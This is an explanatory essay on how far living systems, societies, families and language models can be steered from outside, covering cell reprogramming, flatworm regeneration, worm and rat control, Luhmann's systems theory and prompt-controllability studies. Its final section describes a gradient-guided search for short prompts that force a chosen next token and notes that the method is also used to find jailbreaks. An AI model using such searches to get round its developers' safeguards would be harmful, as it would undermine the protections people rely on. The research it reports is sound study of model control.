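In 2006 the biologists Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka turned skin cells from mice into cells like those of an early embryo, which can develop into any tissue of the body. They used transcription factors, proteins that turn genes on or off. As *Cellular Reprogramming Using Defined Factors and MicroRNAs* recounts, they tried more than 20 of these proteins and found that four together were enough. Biologists call the resulting cells induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells.

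Takahashi and Yamanaka chose the goal, but they didn't have to work out which of the cell's thousands of genes should be on or off. Once the four proteins had pushed the cell far enough, its own network determined that. But only a small minority of treated cells became stem cells. Those few may have been different from the start, or nearly all the cells may have been able to convert but had to wait for some chance event.

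In *Direct cell reprogramming is a stochastic process amenable to acceleration* (2009), Hanna, Saha and colleagues tested these explanations with mice whose cells carried copies of the four genes that a drug could switch on. Every cell had the same copies in the same places, so differences in how the genes had entered the cells could not explain differences in the outcome. Earlier work with such cells had raised the yield about a hundredfold, but still only 1 to 20 per cent of them produced iPS cells after three or four weeks.

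The researchers placed each immature B cell, a type of blood cell, in its own well. They kept the drug on for months while the cells multiplied, and checked every week for a green glow, which showed that a typical stem-cell gene had become active. The share of wells containing iPS cells rose from 3 to 5 per cent after two weeks to more than 92 per cent by week 18, so the ability to convert is not limited to a few special B cells.

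It doesn't mean that 92 per cent of the cells converted. A well counted as a success if more than 0.5 per cent of the cells sampled from it glowed, and it held about a million cells. Hanna and colleagues modelled the process with a constant chance of conversion, which in simplified form gives

P = 1 − e^(−kNt)

Here P is the share of wells in which at least one cell has converted, N is the number of cells in a well, t is the time in weeks, and k is the chance that a given cell converts in a given week. If P reaches 0.92 after about 16 weeks with a million cells, k is about one in six million. Almost every original cell had a descendant that converted, although any particular cell was very unlikely to convert.

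The researchers could change the odds of success. When they suppressed p53, a protein that restrains cell division, the cells divided about twice as fast, and 93 per cent of the wells succeeded within 8 weeks, compared with 17 weeks for ordinary cells. Both groups took a median of about 70 cell divisions. Adding a fifth transcription factor, Nanog, reduced the median to about 50. But neither the time on the drug nor the rate of division predicted when a particular well would succeed.

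Some of this delay comes from the method. Hanna and colleagues point out that when biologists instead transfer the nucleus of a mature cell into an egg, one of its main stem-cell genes becomes active again within one or two divisions. The egg evidently supplies something that the four proteins lack. Unpredictability in one experiment is weak evidence that cells in general are hard to direct, because a better method may remove much of it.

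The iPS cells in the study kept growing as stem cells after the researchers withdrew the drug. This fits the view that cell types are attractors and makes the experiment a case of selection. The experimenters could choose the final cell type and make conversion more likely, but they couldn't choose which cell would convert or when.

### Selecting a cell instead of changing it

Biologists have also tried direct reprogramming, in which they turn one mature cell type into another without going through the stem-cell state. *Neural crest precursors from the skin are the primary source* reports that neurons made this way from skin cells come mostly from precursors of the neural crest, an embryonic tissue whose descendants normally include neurons. If so, the treatment mainly brought out an ability that a few cells in the dish already had, rather than converting ordinary skin cells.

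Hanna and colleagues ruled out this explanation for B cells, so the answer differs from one procedure to another. Experimenters can distinguish the two explanations by following single cells, as Hanna and colleagues did, but not by measuring the yield alone.

A cell being converted to one type may also start to become others. In *Competing dynamic gene regulatory networks involved in fibroblast reprogramming*, researchers used two transcription factors to turn fibroblasts, a common cell of connective tissue, into precursors of blood cells. The treated cells uniformly shut down their fibroblast genes, but at intermediate stages they showed signs of conflicting fates, including becoming neurons. When the researchers blocked signals associated with the neuronal fate, more cells turned into blood precursors. In Willems's terms, they removed some of the histories that the cell's laws allowed,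 which made the one they wanted more likely.

Cells that turn into an unwanted type can be a medical risk. According to the review *In Vivo Direct Reprogramming*, the cell's own gene networks determine the path of conversion, which often passes through states like those of a developing embryo. For example, two factors that turn fibroblasts towards liver produce precursors that can settle in the intestine as well. *Proliferation history and transcription factor levels drive direct conversion* notes that higher levels of the factors generally go with higher rates of conversion, but that biologists still know little about how the proportions of the factors affect the outcome. So an experimenter may know that a set of factors produces one cell type without knowing what other types it produces or how to prevent them.

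### Two-headed flatworms

Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a piece, and normally restore exactly what is missing. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) changed what such pieces regrow without changing their genes. They cut the heads and tails off worms of the species *Dugesia japonica* and kept the middle pieces in octanol for the first three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, small channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrically charged particles. The pieces then finished regrowing in plain water.

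After three weeks, 25 per cent of the worms had a head at each end and 72 per cent looked normal. The rest had no eyes and no clear shape. All the worms came from one clone, so genetic differences could hardly explain the different outcomes.

Researchers would usually count the normal-looking worms as those on which the treatment had failed. Durant and colleagues cut them again, up to eight weeks after the first operation and this time in plain water, and 23 per cent regrew with two heads. Octanol leaves the tissue within about a day, so no drug remained to cause this. They went on to try other combinations:

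| Worm before the cut | Where its middle piece regrew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never treated | Water | One head |
| Never treated | Octanol | 25% had two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 23% had two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 24.5% had two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | SCH-28080 | 1% had two heads |
| Two-headed | Water | 100% had two heads |
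| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 34% had one head |

The drug SCH-28080 blocks an ion pump and makes the inside of the worm's cells more negative. The worms that it returned to one head kept that form through at least four more rounds of cutting, so the reversal was as lasting as the original change.

The normal-looking worms regenerated as if at random, with one head more likely than two. If each cut in water makes about a quarter of them two-headed and no two-headed worms change back, about 75 of 100 normal-looking worms still have one head after one more cut, 56 after two and 42 after three. Durant and colleagues also found that two neighbouring pieces of a treated worm could grow different numbers of heads, so the state of the whole worm had not determined the outcome for each piece.

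To find out what the treatment had changed, the researchers compared normal-looking treated worms with untreated ones. The two groups had the same mature tissues, the same activity in the head and tail genes they checked, and the same distribution of stem cells, but a voltage-sensitive dye showed a difference. In an untreated worm, cells near the head are less negative inside than cells near the tail. In treated worms that went on to grow two heads, the tail had a voltage like that of a head.

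This is good evidence that voltage matters, particularly because a drug that changes voltage also changes the result. But the measurements concentrated on worms that later grew two heads, so they don't show that anyone could have predicted from voltage which worms would grow them. The dye also reveals only the outermost layers of cells.

### Did the drug instruct the worm?

Durant and colleagues call the voltage pattern "functionally instructive", meaning that changing it changes the body the worm regrows, and their experiments support this. Octanol does not meet Maturana's far more demanding sense of "instructive", because the drug contains no description of the body that regrows. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, researchers gave octanol to beheaded *Girardia dorotocephala* worms. Some regrew heads shaped like those of three other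 species, with matching changes in brain shape and stem cell distribution. The same drug can thus produce a second head in one species and change the head's shape in another. The operations also differed, which may account for part of the contrast.

It is harder to tell whether the experimenters selected the two-headed form or altered the worm's repertoire. Very thin pieces of untreated planarians sometimes grow two heads in plain water, so in that respect the experimenters used octanol to select a form that the worm could already build and sustain. However, the treated worms that looked normal reacted to a standard cut in a way that untreated worms never do, which looks like a change in the repertoire.

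Both descriptions can be correct, just as rewiring a fan can count as an input if the wiring is part of the fan's state. If a worm's state includes only its anatomy, octanol changed the rule for what follows a cut, but if the state also includes voltage, octanol moved the worm to another state under the same rule. Including voltage is more useful here because it led the researchers to a second drug that could undo the change. Under either description, they could set the odds for a group of worms but not the outcome for a single worm.

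### Predicting which neurons matter

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them. It is also transparent, and its neurons are much the same from one worm to the next, as *Optogenetic manipulation of neural activity in C. elegans* (2013) explains. These features make it a good animal for testing the mathematics of controllability.

In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2017), Yan, Vértes and colleagues built a linear model with 279 of the worm's neurons, using those that sense a gentle touch as inputs and the 95 body muscles as outputs. They calculated from the wiring that signals entering at the touch neurons could control 89 of the muscles independently. They then removed each of 103 neuron classes from the model in turn to see whether that number fell.

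In the model, removing most classes of neuron did not reduce the number of muscles that could be controlled independently. Removing any of nine classes did, and eight of those were already known to affect movement. The ninth was a single neuron, PDB. Its importance is not obvious from a map of connections alone, because the muscles it reaches can still receive signals by other routes when it is gone. But in the model, PDB is one of five motor neurons that carry independent signals to a group of seven muscles, so at most five of those muscles can be controlled independently. Removing PDB lowers that limit to four.

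The researchers then destroyed PDB with a laser in 43 living worms and compared them with worms given a sham operation. A healthy worm usually makes its sharpest turns towards its belly. The worms given the sham operation made 81.9 per cent of these turns towards the belly, and the worms without PDB made 63.8 per cent.

The model also made a more surprising prediction about the six neurons in the DD class, which have similar connections. It predicted that losing any one of the last three would reduce control, while losing any one of the first three would not. The researchers reported tests of four of them. Destroying DD04 or DD05 changed how the worms moved their tails, while destroying DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect. A random guess about which two of the four mattered would be right one time in six, so the result supports the method but doesn't prove it.

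These experiments tested what the worm loses when part of its nervous system is missing. The experimenters did not drive a worm into a chosen posture. Yan and colleagues note that finding the inputs to do that would require accounting for the non-linear behaviour of neurons, and that their linear model was meant only to identify which neurons are necessary.

Their rule for counting signals is also open to Cowan and colleagues' objection that one signal can in principle control many nodes if these return to rest at different rates. The correct predictions therefore don't show that a worm without PDB can control one fewer muscle in the strict mathematical sense. They suggest that counting independent routes is a useful guide to which neurons matter in practice, at least in this animal. Adding, deleting or rewiring up to 100 connections in the model didn't change the prediction for PDB, which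 is reassuring because the map comes from only a few worms and contains errors.

### Steering a worm with light

In *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents*, Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan steered living worms using optogenetics, a technique in which researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then change the neurons' activity by shining light on them. A computer program controlled the light, and its task was to get a worm to a target. The program learned by reinforcement, trying out actions and coming to prefer those that earned a reward.

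The program learned its policy by interacting with the worm, so nobody had to give it the rule that turns light into movement. Li and colleagues connected the program to very different parts of the nervous system, and it adapted to each. It only had to learn which flashes helped in a particular task, so it could steer the worm even though von Foerster's argument about non-trivial machines makes such steering seem out of reach.

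By adding the light-sensitive protein, the experimenters altered the worm's repertoire of responses, because light could now excite or silence neurons that it could not before. Maturana would say that they changed the worm's structure and with it the domain of its perturbations. The program then selected among movements that the worm's nerves and muscles could already produce. The effect of a flash depended on which neurons carried the protein, so the light triggered a turn but did not specify it. The program could still pick a direction and steer the worm that way through its own responses.

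### Rats that turn on command

*Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar, Xu and Hawley, 2002) describes how experimenters guided rats much as an operator guides a robot. Science News' *Rescue Rat* describes how they trained five rats, each with electrodes in its brain and a backpack of electronics. When a rat came to a turning in a maze, the experimenters stimulated the brain region that processes signals from the whiskers, which mimicked a touch on one side. If the rat turned towards that side, they rewarded it by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a brain pathway involved in pleasure.

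The same reward also kept the rats moving forward. According to Genome Biology (2002), an operator could guide them through pipes and around mazes from up to 500 metres away. Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* reports that they also crossed piles of broken concrete and went into brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid.

Training changed the rat's repertoire by making a false touch on its whiskers a signal to turn. The operator could then choose left or right at each junction. The rat still worked out how to place its feet, keep its balance and climb over the rubble. To make a wheeled robot do the same, an engineer would have had to solve those problems first.

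Even continuous rewarding stimulation could not make a rat jump from a dangerous height, according to a news story republished by innovations-report. In the same story, Talwar says that the rats are not zombies and that "they work with their instincts". Similarly, the demonstrator with the rubber bands could not easily move the knot against the volunteer's wishes. The comparison is imperfect, because the reward did overcome the rats' dislike of bright open spaces. Some instincts may therefore resist the reward more strongly than others, and a refusal to jump under one kind of stimulation doesn't prove that no treatment could make a rat do it.

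### Levin's ranking of influences

The American biologist Michael Levin, in whose laboratory Durant and colleagues worked, has proposed ranking systems by the kind of influence that works on them. To change what a clock does, someone has to alter its parts. A thermostat has a set point, which its owner can change without touching the wiring. A dog can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to reasons. The further up this scale a system is, the less an outsider has to know about its mechanism to change what it does.

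Levin's paper *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* treats the form that an animal regrows as a set point of this kind. Besides flatworms, it describes deer wounded on a branch of an antler. After that antler falls off, the next year's antler grows an extra point in the same place, and this can recur in later years. In Levin's view, the wound changes the form towards which the tissue grows, but not the machinery that does the growing.

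This is good as advice to experimenters. Nobody knows nearly enough to build a flatworm's second head gene by gene, but when experimenters changed the voltage pattern for a few days, the worm's own cells built one.

The experiments on flatworms do not show whether words such as "memory" and "set point" add anything to a description in terms of attractors. A sceptic can object that two attractors would be enough to explain why two-headed worms stay two-headed, and that a light switch also stays where someone leaves it. Levin could answer that a worm, unlike a light switch, restores its form after many different cuts, but a system with attractors also returns to the same state from many starting points.

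The ranking also orders whole systems, although the same system may need different kinds of influence for different results. It may be more accurate to rank pairs of a system and a goal. A reward was enough to make a rat enter a bright arena but not to make it jump. Li and colleagues' worms received no reward, since the program did the learning, and the method worked only in worms with altered neurons.

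Experimenters cannot yet set the number of heads a flatworm grows as reliably as a dial sets a thermostat. Octanol gave a quarter of the worms a second head and left most of the others with a hidden tendency to grow one. The drug that reverses the effect worked on a third of the two-headed worms.

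## Can a society or a family be directed from outside?

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied Maturana and Varela's concept of autopoiesis to society and concluded that a government cannot steer its country's economy and can at most irritate it. Many political scientists objected, since they studied steering (in German, *Steuerung*). Mayntz's *Steering* defines political steering as a deliberate attempt to guide or direct society or parts of it, including the economy. In the same years, some family therapists drew a similar lesson from Maturana and stopped trying to tell families how to change.

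### A society made of communications

A cell consists of molecules that produce more molecules. Luhmann gave communications the same role in a society. A question leads to an answer, an invoice to a payment, and a lawsuit to a judgment that later lawsuits cite. In a passage on the web page *Extracts from Luhmann*, he explicitly adopts the biologists' definition of an autopoietic system, in their own words. In this theory, people are part of society's surroundings rather than elements of it, although society could not exist without them.

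Luhmann held that modern society has split into function systems such as the economy, law, science and politics, each with a two-valued code. Mayntz and Scharpf (2005), in *Politische Steuerung*, give the codes as paying or not paying for the economy, legal or illegal for law, and having or not having power for politics. A communication can connect only to others in the same code, so a law against pollution enters a company's accounts as a cost. Luhmann called such an outside event an irritation, which a system either turns into information of its own kind or ignores. He expected ecological problems to produce rhetoric in politics, higher prices in the economy and research projects in science (Mölders 2021, *Irritation Design*).

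Luhmann accepted that governments affect the economy. But he defined steering as an attempt to reduce a difference, such as the gap between present pollution and the level a government wants. A government can ban something or make it expensive, changing how attractive a firm's options are. The firm still decides by its own calculations, and it may go bankrupt instead of becoming cleaner. In 1988 he wrote that the political system can steer only itself. Its effects on the rest of society are enormous, he added, but they are no longer steering. In *Politische Steuerung*, a short text reprinted in 2020, he went further and said that the answer to whether societies can be steered must be no, because the question is wrongly put.

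An irritation is much the same as a perturbation in Maturana's sense, and it allows as much control. For example, a finance minister who knows how firms calculate may be able to choose a tax that produces the response she wants.

### Whom does a policy address?

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf made a similar point when he debated Luhmann at a congress in Darmstadt in September 1988. His contribution appeared in 1989 and is now in his *Ausgewählte Aufsätze aus den Jahren 1972 bis 2010*. He argued that if Luhmann were right, it would be surprising how much works. Oil companies protested against unleaded petrol but sold it once environmental policy required it. Schools introduced the "new mathematics" after political intervention and later dropped it. In Britain, pressure to contain health costs had led doctors to give up transplants and expensive machine-based treatment for older patients.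 Scharpf admitted that these examples were trivial, but he had chosen clear-cut cases because Luhmann never drew a sharp line between steering a system and influencing it.

Scharpf's main objection was that policies address actors (people and organisations), not function systems. An organisation has to understand more than one code, which is why companies have legal departments and large research institutes have a commercial director as well as a scientific one. Politicians can also learn enough about other fields to foresee reactions. He remarked that nobody has to speculate in currencies to work out how speculators will respond to a decision.

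Luhmann's second argument, which didn't depend on codes, was that whoever brings a purpose into the world must then play against the world with it, and it will not turn out as planned. Scharpf answered with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. If the players each take the others' likely moves into account, the outcome is often predictable, even when none of them likes it.

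This also lets him explain why some sectors are harder to steer than others. Suppose two competing firms each earn 10 million a year and a filter costs 2 million. If only one firm has to fit the filter, its rival undercuts it and takes 3 million of its profit. A law that binds both firms leaves each with 8 million, so neither gains an advantage. If the rival is abroad and the law doesn't apply to it, the home firm earns 5 million and the rival 13 million. The home firm interprets the law through the same code in both cases, but in the second it has a strong reason to close or move.

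Scharpf expected steering to work best where organisations dominate, because organisations depend on law and money, the two main tools of government. But a well-organised sector can also resist, since its associations may become partners that the government has to bargain with and that can block its plans. He conceded that failed or abandoned attempts at steering outnumber the successes, and saw this as a reason to study the conditions for success, which Luhmann's theory gave no way to state.

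Scharpf (1991) accepts that function systems such as law, the economy and science have their own criteria of relevance and logic of development. He wrote that state socialism had shown that subjecting them directly to political logic stops them from performing well. So a government that can get unleaded petrol into the pumps may still be unable to run an oil industry by decree.

### Did globalisation prove Luhmann right?

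By 2005 national governments clearly had less control over their economies than in the 1960s. Luhmann had once compared economic policy to the Hopi rain dance. In a lecture accepting a prize founded in his memory, Scharpf and the sociologist Renate Mayntz asked whether this loss of control proved him right. They recalled an old Baptist who, asked if he believed in infant baptism, said he had seen it done. The story implied that they had likewise seen governments steer economies.

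Mayntz and Scharpf had seen governments steer their economies in the 1970s, when Austria, Sweden and West Germany coped with international economic shocks much better than other countries. They don't infer that any government can do this at will. They compare the countries to boats in a regatta, with different equipment, unreliable compasses and changing weather. The crews can't be sure when they will arrive, but they can still steer.

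Mayntz and Scharpf explain the later loss of control by political decisions. Foreign trade and investment peaked just before the First World War, collapsed between the wars, and returned to their earlier level only at the end of the 1980s. If the economy had simply been closing itself off from politics, the trend would probably have been steadier. Governments put up barriers in the 1930s and later chose to remove them. Mayntz and Scharpf regard the removal of controls on moving capital abroad as the most important step, because investors no longer had to accept the after-tax return their own state allowed.

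Mayntz and Scharpf also argue that economists changed governments' minds by talking to them. A group from Oxford held a seminar, which later became famous, for James Callaghan's Labour cabinet in Britain, and economists took posts in finance ministries and central banks. This is hard to reconcile with Luhmann's view that one system can only irritate another. His supporters could reply that politicians adopted only the ideas that helped them against the opposition, but that would have to be shown case by case. They have a stronger argument in a point that Mayntz and Scharpf both accept, that governments may have misjudged the later consequences of what they did. Governments deliberately opened their economies, and perhaps did not foresee how much control they would lose.

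### Are societies autopoietic at all?

Maturana thought that Luhmann had misused the concept of autopoiesis. In *From Being to Doing* (2004), a book of conversations with Bernhard Poerksen, he objected that molecules produce other molecules by interacting, whereas communications lead to further communications only with the help of living people. A theory that puts people outside society therefore leaves out what produces the communications.

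Luhmann's defenders can answer that a cell also depends on things outside it, such as food. The comparison is weak because a cell's own reactions assemble its proteins, using the energy and material that food supplies, whereas people outside the supposed system compose every sentence in a conversation.

Varela preferred to call human institutions autonomous. In a passage quoted by Whitaker, he says that an autopoietic system can play an allopoietic role in a larger system. For example, a baker keeps producing his own cells while an observer describes him as the part of a firm that makes bread. On this view, a firm can consist of living systems without being a living system itself.

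Whether societies are autopoietic matters less for steering them than one might expect. Structural determinism applies to them either way, and a brewer can control yeast even though yeast is autopoietic. Scharpf suspected that autopoiesis did less to rule out steering than Luhmann's decision to count only communications as parts of society, which left nobody in the theory who could steer.

### Laws that require a plan

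The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner and the sociologist Helmut Willke accepted much of Luhmann's theory but looked for ways in which governments could still be useful. Teubner described what he called a regulatory trilemma. A law that ignores how the regulated field works can fail in three ways:

- The field ignores the law. Firms file the required forms and carry on as before.
- The law damages the field. For example, teachers may spend so much time documenting their lessons that they teach worse.
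- The field damages the law. Legislators add exceptions for every special case until judges can no longer apply the rules consistently.

His remedy was reflexive law, which regulates procedures and leaves the results to those involved. In collective bargaining, for example, the law sets who may negotiate and when workers may strike, but employers and unions settle the wage. In Willke's version, steering through context, the state shapes the conditions under which other systems make their own decisions. He hoped this would lead them to reflect on how their decisions affect others. A chemical company, for instance, would come to see itself as part of the neighboring town's surroundings and limit its options accordingly.

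Mölders points out that a great deal has to go right for this to work. A system notices only a few of countless communications, fewer still lead it to reflect, and even fewer lead it to do something useful. He adds that some groups are better than others at making a message hard to ignore. Willke and Teubner themselves later included citizens' movements, campaign groups and the media among those who could prompt such reflection, so the prompt need not come from the state.

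Pollution planning laws in the United States provide a test. By the mid-1990s, 14 states required factories to examine their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. The laws did not specify a technology or the size of the reduction. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear compared how toxic releases changed at plants in states with such laws and at plants elsewhere. Her data covered about 31,000 manufacturing plants and came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register to which plants report their own releases. The comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between plants and of nationwide changes such as a recession.

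Plants subject to the laws cut their reported releases by about 30 per cent more than the others. They were also more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The effect lasted up to six years after a state adopted its law, and Bennear found no clear one after that. Perhaps managers who had to look for savings found the cheap ones first and then ran out of them.

That is a large effect for a law that doesn't require any reduction. It suggests that many managers had not looked for ways to make reductions, and that a legislature can get them to look without knowing anything about their machinery. Because the states left the choice of measures to thousands of different plants, they also didn't have to devise a response for each one, as they might otherwise have had to under Ashby's law of requisite variety.

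The evidence has weaknesses. States chose whether to adopt such laws, and those that did may have differed in other ways that changed over time. The register records chemicals in pounds, so a plant that replaces a mild chemical with a smaller amount of a more poisonous one appears to improve. Plants also don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a certain amount, so some of the decline may come from plants that fell just below that limit.

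Even if taken at face value, the study supports only a modest kind of steering. The legislators chose a direction, and on average the plants moved in it for some years, but the legislators could not have promised a particular level of pollution. A government could specify the result for unleaded petrol because it was regulating a single product that inspectors can test. Planning laws make more sense where officials don't know what each plant could achieve, but a government that needs a river to be safe by a certain date would be unwise to rely on them alone.

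### Therapy without instruction

In a footnote to his reply, Scharpf conceded to Luhmann that a state has limited power to change how families live through law and money. But he attributed this mainly to the restraint of constitutional democracies, since totalitarian states have more effective means. Family therapists work on a smaller scale and usually with the family's consent, so one might expect them to have more success.

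Many therapists in the 1970s saw themselves as experts who could diagnose what was wrong with a family and give it tasks to put it right. If the family didn't change, they said it was resisting. The American psychologist Paul Dell attacked this idea in 1982, and in *Understanding Bateson and Maturana* (1985) he called instructive interaction a myth. In his view, therapists were wrong to call it resistance when a family ignored their advice, because the family was responding in the only way its members' structure allowed. The therapist had misjudged what the advice would do.

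Dell's argument encouraged therapists to regard what they said as a perturbation and to watch how the family responded. These therapists borrowed much of their technique from a group in Milan that had developed circular questioning. A therapist might ask a son what his father does when his mother and sister argue, instead of asking the mother why she argues with her daughter. The son's answer shows everyone in the room how one member sees the others, and the family may or may not use it. Gianfranco Cecchin, one of the Milan therapists, recommended that therapists be curious about a family rather than hold a fixed idea of how it ought to be.

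This is sensible advice for a therapist who doesn't know how a family will react, but it doesn't follow from Maturana's argument, since direct instructions are perturbations too. Some parents do put their child to bed at eight because a therapist told them to. Whether questions work better than instructions depends on the family and the problem, and therapists can find out only by comparing results.

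The more serious objection concerns power. Critics, many of them feminists, argued that therapists who treated every event in a family as part of a circle made it hard to hold anyone responsible for it. Michele Bograd (1984) argued that if a therapist describes a man's beating of his wife as one step in a pattern that both partners maintain, the wife appears to share the blame. Dell addressed the problem in *Violence and the Systemic View* (1989), distinguishing power as a scientific explanation, which he still rejected, from power as something people experience.

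The therapist has power too. She decides who attends and which questions to ask, and in some cases she reports to a court that can take the children away. Calling what she does a perturbation does not reduce that power and may make it harder for the family to see.

Structural determinism does not excuse violence. A husband who hits his wife decides to do so and knows what is likely to happen, even though her bones determine how they break. Scharpf, arguing against Luhmann, used a legal doctrine of intent that also fits this case. Someone who foresees a result and accepts it counts as having willed it, even if the result also depended on how others would react. By that standard, a therapist who can foresee how a family will take a question is responsible for asking it.

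## How far can a language model be steered while it runs?

A language model is a program that continues text. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The calculation depends on weights, often billions of numbers that developers set by training. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to influence a model through its input, its internal activity and its weights. Someone who leaves the weights alone can still change the input and internal activity, but the rule for calculating the next token's probabilities stays fixed.

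*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a control system whose state is the text so far. At each step, either an outsider or the model adds one token. Because the text only grows, the model never returns to an earlier state, so an outsider cannot move it from every state to every other. Researchers instead ask which outputs an outsider can obtain.

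### A conversation as a control system

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, apply control theory to whole conversations, in which a person writes something, the model replies, and the person responds to the reply. They define the following terms:

- The state is the text that opens the conversation and, from then on, the model's latest reply.
- The input is what the person writes at each turn.
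- The readout turns a reply into a measurement, such as its length or a score for how formal it is.
- The reachable set, for a given opening and number of turns, contains every measurement that some sequence of inputs can produce.
- The controllable set contains the measurements that are reachable from every opening.

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues relax the last definition and require a measurement to be reachable from at least 90 per cent of openings. They also count a target as reached if the score is within 0.1 of it, because a model builds its replies from a finite vocabulary and may have no reply that scores exactly 0.3333 for formality.

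### How many conversations does the test need?

Nobody can read these sets off a model's weights, so Cheng and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and they divide this range into N bins. They draw requests at random, hold m conversations and note the bin in which each final reply falls. If a bin comes up with probability p or more in each conversation, the chance of missing it every time is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this chance down to δ, they need at least one conversation per bin, and

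m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

With ten bins and both δ and p at 5 per cent, the right-hand side is ln(0.005) / ln(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough. With a hundred bins, 149 are enough. The formula is somewhat conservative. When Cheng and colleagues tested it on one model, about 40 conversations were enough to reach the specified reliability.

The formula requires no assumptions about how the model works. Von Foerster's machines seemed hopeless because an observer had to identify the whole rule, whereas this test only measures which results turn up fairly often. An empty bin therefore shows only that requests of the kind sampled rarely lead there, and some other prompt might lead there every time. For example, a lock with a ten-digit code would fail the test, since 104 random codes would almost certainly leave it shut.

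To estimate the controllable set, Cheng and colleagues repeat the test from many openings and keep only the results they reached from every one. Their formula requires at least 57 openings at the settings they used. A result that is reachable from 95 per cent of openings meets the 90 per cent standard, but has only about a 5 per cent chance of being reachable from all 57. A model that fails the test may therefore still be controllable by the researchers' own definition.

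### Asking for a given formality

In the main experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the user asks for a story with a certain level of formality, and a separate program scores the reply. If the score doesn't match the request, the model automatically gets a message with the requested score, the actual score, and whether its reply was too formal or too informal. The experiment used three small models that anyone can download, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have roughly three to four billion weights each.

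Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all of them tended to be too formal. When the first message included five sample sentences with their scores, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. One turn with examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than five turns of feedback without examples, whereas SmolLM3-3B benefited more from the five turns of feedback.

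Success at one task says little about the next. With five examples, the models could control these shares of the requested range:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | less than 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Odd or even number | less than 100% | 100% | less than 100% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Replies often overshot the target even with such explicit feedback. In one sample conversation, however, the feedback worked well. The user asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 25.65 per cent, and it produced a complaint about the weather that scored 12.27. After one correction, it produced a complaint about the rain that scored 25.24.

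In another case, the target was 96.31 per cent and the first reply scored 99.72. The model then produced an order to proceed to a designated location "at once". When told that this was too formal, it changed the ending to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once". All these replies were within tolerance, so they would count as successes in the test of controllability, even though the feedback was no longer bringing the model closer to the target.

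A model can also be controllable without doing what the request says. Each result has to follow from some request, but that request may describe a different result, just as a fan remains controllable if someone swaps the labels on its buttons. In an extreme case, two image generators received requests for pictures with a given colour saturation. Their pictures covered the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

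Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how far the results were from the requests. They compared Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, giving the models no examples. Larger models were controllable over more of the range and followed requests more closely, although most of the gain in accuracy came among the smaller models. The largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. A model that produced formalities at random would miss by 0.33, the average distance between two random numbers from 0 to 1. Qwen3-4B did much better when given five examples, with a typical error of 0.09.

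The results apply only to these requests, openings and scoring programs, and the models are far smaller than those leading AI companies sell. The improvement with size gives some reason to expect better control of larger models. But the tasks are far simpler than most things people ask for, and even here a model's performance on one task did not predict its performance on another.

### Searching for a prompt

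Cheng and colleagues sampled requests that a person might plausibly write. Bhargava and colleagues had searched for any short string of tokens that would work, including meaningless ones. They took passages from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token.

| Target | Share of targets for which the search succeeded |
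|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in the passage | at least 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens that the model ranked most likely | at least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the ranking (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

The first two figures hold for all three models tested, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. A prompt of four tokens or fewer moved some tokens from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Among the targets the search could reach, unlikely ones did not generally need longer prompts than likely ones.

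Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts, too many for the researchers to try. For prompts of four tokens or more, they used the model's weights to estimate which substitutions would make the target more likely, then tested the best candidates. Other researchers had already used this method to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to write what its developers trained it to refuse. Where the search failed, a suitable prompt may still exist, so the percentages are minimums.

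Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a prompt can steer a single attention layer, where tokens in a language model affect one another. The layer's output combines a contribution from the prompt with one from the existing text. If the existing text pushes the output too far from the target, a short prompt cannot cancel the push, because the amount a prompt can cancel is at most proportional to its length. A whole model has many layers and other components, so the theorem doesn't determine what the whole model can be made to produce.

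The experiments show that a word's low probability under the model is little protection against an outsider who has the weights and time to search for a prompt that produces it. They cover only a single token of output, so they don't show that anyone could find a short prompt for a chosen paragraph.

### What can people get a model to write?

Most people who use a language model can't calculate a prompt from its weights. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured how well they do without such help. If a user's result falls short of the best one imaginable, the shortfall has two parts:

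shortfall = (best imaginable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user got)

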